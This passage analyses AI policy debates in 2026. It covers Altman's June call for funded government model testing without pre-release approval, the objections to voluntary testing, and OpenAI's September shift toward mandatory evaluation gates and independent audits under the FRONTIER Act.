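In June 2026 Altman urged Congress to fund more government testing but not to require government approval before a model's release. Stanciuc reported that Altman wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more scientists there with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

There is a good argument for this order of priorities. An agency that can't test models well would block safe ones or approve dangerous ones, so it needs the scientists before it needs the power to stop a release. Even without that power, better-funded testers would give Congress a second account to compare with a company's testimony. The shutdown of Anthropic's models a week later showed how disruptive government control can be when the reasons are secret.

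The usual objection is that voluntary testing lets a company decide whether the government sees a model at all, and what to do about a bad result. In September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups similarly worried that Senate negotiations OpenAI supported could let the industry police itself. Those talks were separate from Altman's June proposal. The Hugging Face breach also poses a difficulty for his position, because it happened during an internal test, and a review just before release might have come too late to prevent it.

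OpenAI changed its position after the breach. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the mandatory standards the company requested in September included independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, then endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. A gate could require only that a company finish its tests before release, or it could let someone else block the release if the model fails, which Altman opposed in June.
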